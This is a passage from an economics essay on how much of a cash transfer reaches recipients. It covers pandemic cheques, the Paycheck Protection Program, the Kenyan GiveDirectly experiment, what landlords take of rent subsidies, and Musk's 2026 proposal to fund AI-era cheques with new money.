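The evidence for the first stage of trickling up is better because it does not depend on these wealth figures. Low-balance accounts emptied first, and by mid-2022 the half of households that had received most of the aid held about a fifth of the savings. The evidence that people at the bottom gained is stronger still. *Earnings Business Cycles* (Larrimore, Mortenson and Splinter, 2023) uses tax records to follow individual workers. Among those who began in the lowest-paid fifth, median real earnings including government relief rose 66% in 2020. The same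 measure had fallen 24% after the previous two recessions.

### How much the payments added to inflation

In April 2021, a month after the third round of payments began, economists at the New York Fed argued on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2021), that Americans were unlikely to rush to spend their savings and cause a surge in demand. Inflation excluding food and energy rose from an annual rate of about 0.5% in the first half of 2020 to 4.9% in the second half of 2021.

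Bardóczy and colleagues estimate that excess savings account for 1.8 percentage points of that rise, or about 40% of it. The estimate depends heavily on how strongly prices respond when demand raises firms' costs, which economists have long found hard to measure:

| Assumed response of prices to costs | Share of the rise in inflation due to excess savings |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (very weak) | 8% |
| 0.025 | 21% |
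| 0.05 (their preferred value) | 42% |
| 0.075 | 61% |
| 0.10 (strong) | 78% |

They took 0.05 from a study of the prices and costs of individual firms, which is better evidence than national averages. They also cite Giannone and Primiceri (2024), who used a different statistical method and concluded that strong demand contributed substantially to the inflation. Still, the only fairly confident conclusion is that the effect accounted for some of the inflation, but not all of it. The estimate also covers more than the cheques, because excess savings include unemployment benefits and money people saved by staying at home.

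If prices rise 1.8% more than they otherwise would have, a household that spends $50,000 a year pays $900 more for the same things. A family that received several thousand dollars in cheques still has a net gain after a year, but a single person whose income was just too high for a cheque has a net loss unless their income rises too.

American consumption recovered much faster than the euro area's. By the first quarter of 2021 it was about 1% above its level at the end of 2019, while consumption in the euro area was still about 9% below. The American government ran a deficit before interest of over 13% of GDP in 2020, compared with less than 6% in the euro area. Bardóczy and colleagues think the transfers can explain a consumption gap of this size, although lockdowns also differed between the two.

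### Paying employers instead

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) gave money to firms and relied on them to pass it to workers. A business with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs through its bank, and the government would forgive the loan if the firm spent at least 60% of it on pay and kept its staff. Congress loosened these conditions in June 2020. By late 2021 firms had applied for forgiveness on 94% of the loans made in 2020, and the government had approved nearly all of those applications.

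The payroll rule did less than it seems to, because firms could spend the loans on wages they would have paid anyway. Suppose a firm would have paid $100,000 in wages over the period without a loan. If it borrows $100,000 and spends it on wages, it meets the conditions, and the owner keeps the $100,000 the firm had set aside for wages. No worker is better off. The money reached workers only where a firm would otherwise have laid them off.

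Autor and colleagues measured the loans' effect on jobs using data from ADP, which processes the pay of over 26 million Americans. They compared firms just below the 500-employee limit with those just above it. The two groups cut jobs at the same pace until the loans began. A month later, employment had fallen about 4 percentage points less at the firms below the limit, but the gap had closed by September 2020. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, they compared early borrowers with late ones and found a larger effect, with employment about 12% higher five weeks after a loan.

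From these results they estimated that the 2020 loans, which totalled $510 billion, saved the equivalent of 2 to 3 million jobs for a year. The average cost per worker was $58,200, so $115 billion to $175 billion, or 23% to 34% of the money, paid wages that workers would otherwise have lost. The rest went to owners, and to landlords, lenders and suppliers who might otherwise have gone unpaid. Each job saved for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. The government aimed the 2021 loans at firms that had lost revenue, but the loans had no detectable effect on jobs, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way.

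Most owners of the businesses that received Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans were rich. Even using their higher estimate of wages saved, Autor and colleagues found that the top fifth of households by income received 72% of the PPP money and the bottom fifth less than 3%. A later change in tax rules gave the top fifth about $85 billion more. The stimulus cheques were worth about the same in each of the lower four fifths and less in the top fifth. For the poorest fifth, the cheques and unemployment benefits each replaced about 17% of a year's income. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each dollar of cheques raised GDP by 60 cents, against 36 cents for the PPP.

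In *The Paycheck Protection Program* (2026), Splinter, Love and colleagues linked the loans to tax records and reached a more favorable conclusion. They estimate that about half of the relief benefited workers, and that it raised incomes by 18% in the bottom fifth and 2% in the top fifth. They also estimate that the government recovered a quarter of the cost because firms and workers paid more tax and fewer people claimed unemployment benefits.

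Part of this disagreement, as in Britain, is about whether to measure gains in money or as a share of income, since 18% of a $20,000 income is $3,600 while 2% of a $300,000 income is $6,000. But the two papers also disagree about how much of the money reached workers, which Autor and colleagues put at a quarter to a third and Splinter and colleagues at half. Splinter and colleagues had the advantage of data on both loans and incomes, while Autor and colleagues had to assume how profits were spread across households. Even if the newer estimate is right, half of the money did not reach the workers whose pay the programme was meant to protect.

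Who received the money first mattered much more than under quantitative easing, because a firm with a forgiven loan gave up nothing in return. Owners who didn't need the money could keep it. The government accepted this because it wanted to act quickly and had no system for checking which small firms were in trouble. Canada at first subsidised wages only at firms whose revenue had fallen by 30% from a year earlier. That test would work badly for jobs lost to AI, because a firm's revenue may rise when it replaces its staff with software.

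## How much of a cash payment prices and rents absorb

A basic income (a regular equal payment to everyone) would be lost entirely to higher prices and rents, as critics often argue, only if sellers could not supply more and buyers kept paying whatever the price. The American pandemic payments did add to inflation, but by far less than it would have taken to cancel them out. A landlord who adds $300 a month because of the payment loses the tenant if a similar flat nearby still costs the old rent. The increase lasts only if there are no spare flats, nobody builds new ones, and tenants would rather hand over the whole payment than share a flat or move somewhere smaller.

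Even if prices rise so much that people together can buy no more than before, an equal payment changes who gets what. Suppose two islanders buy all of a fixed yearly shipment of food, one spending $20,000 and the other $80,000. Each then gets a $5,000 cheque and spends it on food. The same shipment now sells for $110,000, which is 10% more, but the poorer islander's share of it has grown from 20% to 22.7%.

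### Cash in Kenyan villages

The best test of whether shops raise prices when their customers receive cash comes from rural western Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment covering 653 villages with about 300,000 inhabitants, run with GiveDirectly, a charity that one of the researchers co-founded. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households, in three instalments over eight months. Only households living under a thatched roof qualified, about a third of the total. The money equalled 75% of a recipient household's annual spending. In the villages that received it, payments during the peak twelve months equalled about 16% of annual local output.

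People shop and work in neighbouring villages, so simply comparing paid and unpaid villages would miss much of the effect. The researchers therefore randomised twice. They first assigned groups of villages to high or low intensity, then paid two-thirds of the villages in each high-intensity group and one-third in each low-intensity group. Some unpaid villages therefore had more paid neighbours than others, and comparing them shows how far the money spread.

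Eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending about $339 a year more than they otherwise would have, in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. They had probably spent more than that in the first months. Households that received nothing were spending $335 more, a rise of 13%. They had not drawn on savings or borrowed to do this, and recipients gave them almost nothing. Most of their extra income came from wages, because local businesses were selling more. Revenue rose 65% in villages that received payments and 48% in those that did not.

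Adding up these effects, Egger and colleagues estimated a multiplier of about 2.5, meaning that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months. By the usual statistical standards, they could not rule out a multiplier below 1. Leaving out the first nine months, when they had little data, lowers the estimate to 2.1 when measured by spending or 1.4 when measured by income.

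The price results are much more precise. Across more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products, prices rose 0.1% on average, and about 0.4% in the months when the most money reached a market. Profit margins fell from roughly a third of revenue to a little over a fifth, so local businesses did not simply raise prices and keep the money.

### Why the shops could sell more

The average business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour, and most had a single worker. A miller needs a whole mill and has to mind it all day, even if the village's grain takes two hours to grind. If twice as many people bring grain, the miller can serve them with the same mill in the same day. Economists call this idle capacity slack.

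Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, later measured idle capacity, or slack, directly in Kenyan firms by recording how long machines ran and discreetly observing employees at work. They found the most slack in tiny firms and remote places. They then built a model in which a firm uses idle capacity to meet extra orders until it reaches its limit, then raises prices until hiring another worker is profitable. For the Kenyan experiment, the model produced a multiplier of 1.5 and inflation of 1.3%. That is a smaller multiplier and higher inflation than originally estimated, but still a large real gain. When they gave the simulated villages urban features, such as cheap transport to large markets and part-time work, prices rose more and output rose less.

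Prices might also have stayed low because traders brought in goods from elsewhere. Kim and VanVuren (2026) point out in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* that local incomes can help distinguish this explanation from slack. Local incomes rise when idle shops get busier, but they rise little when the extra goods villagers consume are imported. In Kenya income rose about as much as spending, which favours slack. The evidence from price rises is less clear. Walker and colleagues found the most inflation in the busiest markets, as expected under slack, while Egger and colleagues found slightly more in remote ones, though the differences were around a tenth of a percentage point.

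Large enough payments use up a local economy's idle capacity. In Kim and VanVuren's model, the prices of local goods and services stay flat as transfers grow, then start to climb once firms are busy, so a charity does more good by paying more villages than by paying each household more. They apply the model to a GiveDirectly experiment in Malawi, where payments of about $550 per adult exceed a year's local output in most of the villages. The model predicts that idle capacity can absorb even these payments, which the final survey data will test.

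According to Egger and colleagues, cash payments in Mexico raised prices slightly, and by more in remote villages, while a programme in the Philippines raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%.

The supply of land in the Kenyan villages was fixed. Its estimated price rose 9% to 14%, but the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from no change, and land rents did not rise measurably. Most families there farm their own plots, so if the price did rise, the gain went largely to villagers. Wealthier families, who got no payment because their houses had better roofs, received most of the spillover. Inequality within the villages did not fall measurably.

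A national programme would also differ from the Kenyan transfers in funding and scale. Foreign donors paid for the transfers, so nobody in the area faced higher taxes, and the sums were too small to move Kenya's interest rates or currency. A rich country in which AI has put many people out of work might have plenty of idle workers and half-empty shops, but it would not have empty flats in the cities where people most want to live.

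### What landlords take of a rent subsidy

Economists have used changes to rent subsidies in rich countries to study how rents respond. *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* (Fack, 2006) examines France's extension of housing benefit to all low-income households in the early 1990s. *Does housing allowance feed through into rental prices?* (Viren, 2011) uses records of 50,000 Finnish households that received housing allowance between 2000 and 2008. *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019) examines British cuts that affected about a million households in 2011 and 2012, and cites Gibbons and Manning's study of an earlier British cut. *The Incidence of Housing Allowances* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2015 Finnish reform that made the allowance much more generous for small flats.

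| Study | Change in subsidy | Share that fell to landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Fack | France, extension in the 1990s | 78% |
| Gibbons and Manning | Britain, cut in the 1990s | 60% to 67% |
| Viren | Finland, 2000–2008 | at least a third |
| Brewer and colleagues | Britain, cuts in 2011–12 | about 10% |
| Eerola and colleagues | Finland, increase in 2015 | about 1% |

Part of this range comes from differences in how much of a rent increase each subsidy covers. The Finnish allowance covers 80% of the rent up to a ceiling for someone with little or no income. Below the ceiling, a €100 rent increase costs such a tenant only €20, so they have little reason to refuse it. Above the ceiling, they pay the full €100. More than 80% of the recipients whom Eerola and colleagues studied were above the ceiling, so for most of them the allowance worked much like cash. In Britain, too, at least half the claimants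 were already paying more rent than their benefit covered.

How much of a subsidy goes into rents also depends on tenants' willingness to move. The Finnish reform raised the allowance for flats of 15 to 25 square metres by about €70 a month more than for flats of 35 to 45. Recipients did not move into small flats in response, probably because moving is expensive and most people claim the allowance only for a short time. Without extra demand for small flats, their landlords could not charge more. *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, concludes that subsidies can reach tenants even where housing is scarce, as long as people do not change their housing choices in response.

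The British cuts show the same thing in reverse. Most tenants needed the home they had, so they stayed and paid the difference. But some had been able to claim for more space or a better location than they strictly needed, including single people in their late twenties with a one-bedroom flat and families in central London. These tenants were more willing to give up space or location, and their landlords bore more than a third of the cut. This also helps explain the older British result, because the 1990s cut applied to the claimants with the highest rents for their household size and area.

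The studies also differ in what they compare. Eerola and colleagues compared small flats with larger ones in the same places, which would not detect a generous allowance system pushing up the rents of both. VATT's *Housing allowance has less impact on rents than previously believed*, a press release from the Finnish state's economic research institute about an earlier study by two of the same economists, gives the same warning. Brewer and colleagues compared tenants whose benefit the government had already cut with others still waiting for the cut, which could miss a fall in rents across the whole market. They found similar results for new claimants, where they needed no such comparison group, but they followed rents for less than a year after the main cuts.

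Comparing whole towns can capture effects on everyone's rent, but towns that get more subsidy may differ in other ways. Scott Susin estimated in 2002 that housing vouchers had raised the rents of poor tenants without vouchers by 16%, and critics replied that rents in the areas he compared might have been diverging anyway. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) followed individual homes instead and found no overall effect of additional vouchers on rents. Rents rose most for homes priced near the voucher's ceiling in cities where higher prices lead to little new building.

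French researchers have disagreed about whether housing subsidies raised rents in the 1990s. IGEDD's *The Inflationary Effect of Housing Benefits in France Remains to be Assessed*, from a government inspectorate, argues that younger tenants who moved more often are enough to explain the fast rise in rents for small flats, since landlords can usually raise the rent more between tenancies than during one. But in a study for the Banque de France, Trevien compared similar towns with higher and lower subsidies and found that subsidies raised rents over the two decades after the reform, even for tenants who did not receive them. About 40% of private tenants received subsidies, so landlords could expect subsidised applicants and set rents accordingly.

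An equal cheque would raise most tenants' incomes at the same time, so the effect on the whole market matters most. The Finnish 1% figure is weak evidence of that effect, and the town comparisons are better evidence despite their weaknesses.

### What landlords would take of untied cash

Cash differs from a rent subsidy because the tenant can spend it on anything, and every extra dollar of rent means a dollar less for something else. A simple model shows how much this matters. If incomes rise by $g$ per cent and rents by $p$ per cent, the amount of housing people want changes by $\eta g - \varepsilon_d\,p$ per cent. Here $\eta$ is the income elasticity (how much more housing people want when their income rises by 1%) and $\varepsilon_d$ is the demand elasticity (how much less they want when rents rise by 1%). The amount on offer grows by $\varepsilon_s\,p$, where $\varepsilon_s$ is the supply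 elasticity. Setting the two equal gives

$$p = \frac{\eta\,g}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

Suppose a tenant household with an income of $40,000 and a rent of $12,000 gets a $4,000 cheque, which raises its income by 10%. If the income and price elasticities of housing demand are both 0.7 and the supply elasticity is 0.5, rent rises by (0.7 × 10%) ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 5.8%. That is $700, or 17.5% of the cheque.

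When a subsidy covers a share of whatever rent the tenant pays, the landlord receives $\varepsilon_d/(\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_d)$ of it. In the same market, that is 58%, more than three times as much.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in rent | Extra rent a year | Landlord's share of the cheque | Landlord's share of a rent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new housing) | 10% | $1,200 | 30% | 100% |
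| 0.2 | 7.8% | $933 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | $700 | 17.5% | 58% |
| 1.75 | 2.9% | $343 | 9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | $227 | 6% | 19% |

The row for 0.2 corresponds to Fack's estimate that French landlords took 78% of the benefit. If tenants' demand elasticity was 0.7, that share implies a supply elasticity of about 0.2. Landlords in that market would then have taken only about 23% of an untied payment. This calculation is rough, because the French benefit had a ceiling and many tenants did not get it.

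The supply elasticity of 1.75 is the average for American cities that Albert Saiz estimated in *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (2010), using growth between 1970 and 2000. His estimate is 0.6 for Miami, where the sea and the Everglades limit the land for building, and 2.3 for Houston. At those values, landlords would take about 16% of the cheque in Miami and 7% in Houston. These are long-run figures. Little new housing can be built in the first year or two, so the table's top rows are more accurate for new tenancies in that period. Existing leases delay the increase for other tenants, and only about a fifth of Finnish tenants move in a given year.

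Even if no new housing is built, landlords get only 30% of the cheque, because tenants spend some of the money on other things and want less space as rent rises. Landlords would take all of it only if the demand elasticity also fell to 0.21, meaning that tenants would not give up any space to save money. Rent would then rise by a third, or $4,000.

Poor tenants do worse than the table suggests. A household that spends half of its income on rent would lose 29% of its cheque where the supply elasticity is 0.5. The same cheque is also a larger percentage of a low income, so rents of cheap flats would rise faster than rents of expensive ones. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who supports a basic income, accepts in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?* (2023) that landlords in poorer areas would get some of the money. But he assumes that taxes fund the payments, which would leave better-off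 households with less to spend and put downward pressure on rents and property prices in their neighbourhoods. A cheque financed by debt or new money has no such offset until the government raises taxes.

The model also covers only rent. Tenants would spend most of the remaining $3,300 in places like shops and restaurants, where the Kenyan results suggest prices rise little as long as sellers have spare capacity.

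### Building, land taxes and moving

The table suggests that making housing supply more responsive would help tenants. If a city's supply elasticity rose from 0.5 to 3, each tenant household would keep about $470 more of its $4,000 every year. Trevien's results from France support this. Subsidies raised the rents of one- and two-room flats in the late 1990s, but from 2000 the effect was no longer significant, and the number of one-room flats to let had grown through new construction. For homes with three or more rooms, supply did not respond, and rents stayed higher until at least 2016. Trevien suggests that supply responded differently because landlords can more easily afford small flats, or prefer several small ones to a single large one.

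The French example also shows that the main weakness of building as a remedy is delay. New flats took years to bring relief, and families waited longest, while a cheque would arrive in weeks. Widerquist wants zoning rules that allow or even require denser neighbourhoods, but existing owners gain from scarcity, so they have reason to oppose them. Building also needs land and workers, and a construction boom set off by the cheques could raise the cost of both.

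A land value tax would leave the higher rent in place and take part of it back from the owner. The tax is based on what the plot would be worth without its building, so putting up more flats does not increase the bill. The owner can't easily pass the tax on, because the rent is already as much as tenants will pay for that location, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. If the extra $700 of rent in the example came entirely from the land, a tax on half of all land rent would recover $350, which the government could add to the next cheque. Widerquist even expects rents to fall, because the tax would make it expensive to keep a city plot empty while waiting for its price to rise.

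He gives no estimates. The best evidence on who bears a land tax comes from Denmark, where a 2007 reform of local government changed land tax rates in many municipalities. Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (2018), found that house prices moved by the full value of the expected change in future tax. The people who owned the land at the time therefore bore the whole tax, as theory predicts. A family who bought last year with a large mortgage would thus lose as much as a landlord who had collected rising rents on an identical plot for decades. Phasing the tax in slowly would soften that loss but raise less money in the early years. The land is also hard to value. Widerquist suggests comparing vacant lots with built ones nearby, which is easier in a suburb than in the centre of a large city, where few vacant lots come up for sale.

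The design of the payment can also limit how much of it prices and rents absorb. If the payment is the same everywhere, a tenant who moves somewhere cheaper keeps the difference, which puts some pressure on landlords in expensive cities. Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, found that when American officials raised the voucher ceiling across a whole metropolitan area, landlords gained through higher rents, and tenants' homes and neighbourhoods hardly improved. When officials instead set a ceiling for each neighbourhood based on local rents, voucher holders moved to places with less crime and poverty. Linking a payment to local prices can therefore help tenants if it opens up better areas to them, so uniform payments are not always the better choice. Uniform payments also buy much less in a city like San Francisco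 than in a small town, and a tenant who leaves for cheaper housing may have to leave a job as well. The Finnish tenants stayed put when the allowance made small flats cheaper, which suggests that few people would move for a modest payment.

Several French reports have proposed merging rent subsidies into a single payment that people can spend as they like. By the table's figures, this should sharply reduce what landlords get. Trevien thinks it could help, but warns that rents would still rise if the housing supply did not grow. The transition would be hard on existing tenants, because rents may not fall by as much as the old subsidy had raised them. When Britain cut housing benefit without replacing it, tenants bore about 90% of the loss in the short run.

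## The 2026 proposal to pay federal cheques with new money

American taxpayers and bondholders funded the pandemic cheques, and foreign donors funded the Kenyan transfers. In 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, proposed using new money instead. In a post on X, his social network, on 16 April, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He wrote that this would not cause inflation because AI and robots would add far more goods and services than the government added money.

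Musk later explained his reasoning in an exchange quoted by Ellen Brown, a lawyer who campaigns for public banking. He wrote that in a normal economy, extra money raises prices without giving people more goods. But if AI greatly increases output, he argued, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people" to prevent deflation (falling prices). In June he again predicted deflation and said the Treasury should send people money directly, but he gave no funding mechanism or timetable (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). He was still making the case in September, according to *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026).

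Musk has never said exactly who would create the dollars. But his argument only makes sense if the cheques are paid for with new money, since cheques funded by taxes or bond sales do not change the money supply.

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that Musk was "so wrong on this", that AI would create new jobs as earlier technologies had, and that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it (Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who wants a land tax alongside a basic income, agrees with Musk about sending cheques but not about paying for them with new money. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls Musk's inflation forecast possible but wishful, and expects that governments would eventually have to tax richer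 people to make room for everyone else's spending.

Musk's conclusion follows if four things are true:

1. Prices depend on how much money there is compared with how much there is to buy.
2. AI will raise output very fast.
3. The extra output will arrive no later than the cheques.
4. If prices are stable on average, the cheques cost nobody anything.

### Money, velocity, prices and output

The claim about prices rests on the equation of exchange:

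$$M \times V = P \times Y$$

$M$ is the amount of money, $V$ is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar pays for newly produced goods and services), $P$ is the price level and $Y$ is real output. American households and firms hold about $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits, by the usual broad measure, M2. They buy roughly $31 trillion of output a year, so $V$ is about 1.4. For small changes, the growth rates add up:

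$$\text{money growth} + \text{velocity growth} = \text{inflation} + \text{output growth}$$

If velocity stays the same, money can grow as fast as output with no inflation at all, which is what Musk says.

Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known living defender of this way of thinking. He and John Greenwood wrote in Fortune (2025) that changes in broad money, rather than interest rates, mostly determine how much a country spends. Hanke has called the equation an identity, meaning it is true by definition (Fortune (2022)).

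He is right about that, but the equation can't predict prices without an assumption about velocity. Economists calculate velocity, $V$, by dividing spending by money, so the equation holds whatever happens, and $V$ moved a lot in the episodes that matter here. M2 grew by 26% in the year to February 2021, according to *Musk has identified the right problem, but can he help fix it?*, an article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Inflation didn't peak until June 2022, at 9.1%. In the meantime, much of the new money sat in bank accounts, as the excess savings did, and velocity fell.

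Sceptics of the theory point to the years after 2008, when the Federal Reserve created reserves on a huge scale through quantitative easing (QE) and inflation stayed low. Hanke answers that reserves are the wrong measure because they stay inside the banking system, and that broad money grew slowly in those years because banks were lending little. His reply is fair, but it supports Musk's critics more than Musk, because a cheque deposited in a household's bank account raises broad money one for one, which Hanke would expect to raise prices.

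So the first premise holds roughly, over several years, which is enough to rule out very large cheques unless growth is also very large. *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, in The American Spectator, objects to reducing prices to a ratio between money and goods, but the ratio is still useful for judging how large the cheques could be.

### How large a cheque growth could cover

Musk has forecast that the world economy will grow tenfold in ten years, which he called a "fairly comfortable prediction" (Brown also quotes this). That means growth of 26% a year, about ten times the usual American rate.

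Suppose velocity is constant, the government wants stable prices, and all new money goes out as equal cheques to the 260 million adult citizens of the United States. Money can then grow as fast as output:

| Output growth | New money in the first year | Cheque per adult citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.55 trillion | $2,100 |
| 10% | $2.2 trillion | $8,500 |
| 26% (Musk's forecast) | $5.7 trillion | $22,000 |

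At 26%, the cheque would be worth about $55,000 a year by the fifth year, with no inflation. So if Musk's forecast is right, his arithmetic works, and the income eventually deserves to be called high. At ordinary growth rates, new money covers about $175 a month. (A central bank that aims for 2% inflation could allow another $1,700 a year.)

Even these sums are too generous, because commercial banks also create money when they lend. In an ordinary year, their loans account for most of the growth in deposits. If the government claimed all of that growth for cheques, the central bank would have to stop bank lending from adding to the money supply, with high interest rates or strict limits on banks. People who could no longer get a mortgage as a result would bear part of the cost of the cheques.

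Hanke doubts that growth will reach 26%. He told Business Insider that AI is "very resource-intensive" and needs large amounts of water, power and physical capital, so the idea that it will become nearly free is a fantasy (TechSpot). Some critics still cite MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only about 1% to the economy by 2035 (Moneywise). He made that estimate in 2024 from what AI could do then, and systems have improved so much since that it is now a poor guide.

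Hanke's point about resources has held up better, though it concerns how fast output can grow. Better AI could eventually design cheaper power plants and build them with robots, but until then output can grow only as fast as the scarcest input allows. Scarcity also lets the owners of power stations and chips charge high prices, so the bottlenecks that slow growth add to the AI windfall.

### Money now, goods later

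In December 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle 2025) reported that Musk expected output growth to overtake money growth within about three years. In July 2026 he told The Economist that goods would be so plentiful by 2036 that money would be irrelevant (Fortune 2026). This abundance had not arrived by September 2026, when the American economy had full employment and inflation had been high for nearly six years (Irwin 2026, *The macroeconomics of $5K checks*).

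The boom may even push prices up first. A data centre uses electricians, copper and electricity for years before anyone benefits from what it produces, and people who expect to be richer start spending early. Economists at the Federal Reserve warned in spring 2026 that excitement about AI could raise prices whether or not the technology pays off (Angelo, 2026, *‘Inflationary surge’*). Fortune (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank has questioned the popular view that AI will bring inflation down.

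Suppose the government sends out cheques that raise spending by 10%, but the extra goods from AI arrive three years later. Until then, people have 10% more dollars to spend on the same amount of goods, so prices rise by roughly 10%. Prices fall again when the extra goods arrive, but that does not compensate people on fixed pensions, who could buy less in the meantime.

The government could avoid this by sending money only when inflation is below target, and in proportion to the gap. Musk's proposal to issue dollars if AI massively increases output amounts to such a rule. But the rule would have paid nothing in 2026, and it fits badly with the reason for the cheques. Brown notes that employers blamed AI for more than 27,000 job cuts in the first quarter of the year. People who lose their jobs need money at once, and the lay-offs could easily come years before the abundance.

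### Flat prices, richer landowners

Suppose now that Musk is right about all of this, and the goods arrive on time and in the right amount. Imagine an economy where people spend half their money on ordinary goods and half on land, meaning the right to live or work in a particular place. They keep to that split whatever happens to prices. In one year:

- cheques raise total spending by 10%, so spending on each half goes up by 10%;
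- AI raises the supply of ordinary goods by 21%;
- the supply of land does not change.

The price of each is spending divided by quantity. Ordinary goods now cost 1.10 ÷ 1.21 = 0.91 times what they did, a fall of 9%. Land costs 1.10 ÷ 1.00 = 1.10 times what it did, a rise of 10%. With equal spending shares, the average price level is the square root of 0.91 × 1.10, which is 1, so average prices are unchanged.

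Musk would call this a success, but the landowner's income is up 10%, and with average prices flat she can buy 10% more. The makers of ordinary goods also take in 10% more money, since they sell 21% more at a price 9% lower. If wages don't rise, the extra money goes to the firms' owners. A tenant who spends 60% of her budget on rent pays 2% more for the same home and goods. A pensioner who owns his home and buys only ordinary goods pays 9% less.

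Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, made this point without the numbers in one of the first replies to Musk's post. He wrote that if everyone gets a high income, everyone competes for the same houses, land and schools. The Henry George School follows the 19th-century American economist who wanted to tax land. Its *What Would Henry George Say?* argues that Musk has a point about goods, whose supply can expand, but that land prices would rise. Money would therefore still matter in 2036, whatever robots can make, because people would need it to outbid one another for pleasant places to live.

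It is tempting to blame the cheques for the landowner's gain, but they didn't cause it. Without them, total spending would have stayed the same and the result would have been:

| Change in price | AI, no cheques | AI and cheques |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | −17% | −9% |
| Land | 0% | +10% |
| Average | −9% | 0% |

In both columns, land gets 21% more expensive relative to ordinary goods and the landowner's rent buys 10% more, in one because her rent rises and in the other because everything else gets cheaper. AI creates this gain by making everything except land abundant.

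What the cheques change is the level of all prices, which ends up 10% higher than it would have been. That takes purchasing power from people in proportion to the dollars they have and gives it back in equal amounts. If the average household has an income of $40,000, and each household gets a cheque for a tenth of that, the first year looks like this, measured in last year's dollars:

| Household income | Purchasing power with AI alone | With AI and a $4,000 cheque |
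|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 |
| $40,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| $100,000 | $110,000 | $104,000 |

The poorest household gains and the richest loses, even though average prices stay the same. The richest household loses because it misses the price fall it would otherwise have enjoyed. Musk's last premise is therefore wrong, though not in a way that should worry supporters of redistribution.

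The second year is more worrying. If the cheque is not repeated, prices stay 10% higher than they would have been without it, and each household needs 10% more income to keep up. Landlords get this automatically because rent is one of the prices that rose. A worker whose pay stays at $20,000 would need $22,000 to buy what she could have bought if prices had not risen. She gained $2,000 in the first year and loses $2,000 in every later year until her wages catch up. Wages would usually catch up within a few years, but they might not if firms can meet extra demand with software. The servants and labourers on set wages whom Cantillon described were in the same position.

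Real cities can add some housing, so rents would rise less than in the example. But people may spend a larger share of their money on housing as everything else gets cheaper, and landowners would then gain more.

### What printing saves

Brown gives the fullest argument for paying the cheques with new money instead of borrowing. She writes that banks create nearly all money as loans but don't create the interest on those loans, which has to come from further borrowing, so debt must grow until borrowers go bankrupt. Federal interest payments already exceed $1 trillion a year. Borrowing from the Federal Reserve would not help, in her view, because the Fed creates reserves and has to pay banks interest on them. She wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, free of debt, as Lincoln's government did with its "greenback" notes in the Civil War.

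The claim about missing interest is mistaken. A baker who owes the bank $5 in interest pays it, the bank pays its cashier, and the cashier buys bread from the baker, so the same $5 can pay interest many times. Debts become unmanageable when they grow faster than incomes for a long time, but that depends on interest rates and budgets and doesn't follow from how banks create money. The greenbacks are not a very encouraging precedent either, because prices in the North rose by roughly three quarters during the war.

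Brown is right that interest on reserves matters, but it also undermines her plan. When people receive Treasury money, they deposit most of it in their banks, and the banks end up with extra reserves at the Federal Reserve, as if the Federal Reserve had paid for the cheques. The economists Claudio Borio, Piti Disyatat and Anna Zabai analysed what can happen next in a 2016 article on "helicopter money", the usual nickname for money-financed transfers.

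If the central bank pays no interest on the new reserves, banks that don't want to hold them will offer them to other banks at any rate above zero, and short-term interest rates will fall to around zero and stay there. That is harmless in a slump but dangerous during inflation. To keep control of interest rates, the central bank has to pay interest on the reserves, and the cheque then costs the public about as much as very short-term borrowing would have. Alternatively, the government can force banks to hold the reserves without interest. This is a tax on banks that their customers will partly pay, through lower interest on deposits or more expensive loans.

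Take cheques of $5,000 for every adult citizen, which cost $1.3 trillion. The Treasury could sell ten-year bonds at 4.92%, the market rate in September 2026. For reserves, suppose that the central bank pays 4%:

| How the government covers $1.3 trillion | Interest per year | Per adult citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bonds at 4.92% | $64 billion | $246 |
| New reserves at 4% | $52 billion | $200 |
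| New reserves, if the rate rises to 6% | $78 billion | $300 |

Printing saves $12 billion a year in the second row and costs $14 billion more in the third. Interest on the bonds goes to bondholders, and interest on reserves goes to banks and, through them, to depositors. Paper cash is the only source of funds on which the government never pays interest, but people hold only as much of it as they find convenient.

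Sanyal's warning that the cheques would bankrupt any government also needs qualifying, because a government that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to pay its debts. If it promises too much, the result is inflation or higher interest rates.

### The case for new money in a slump

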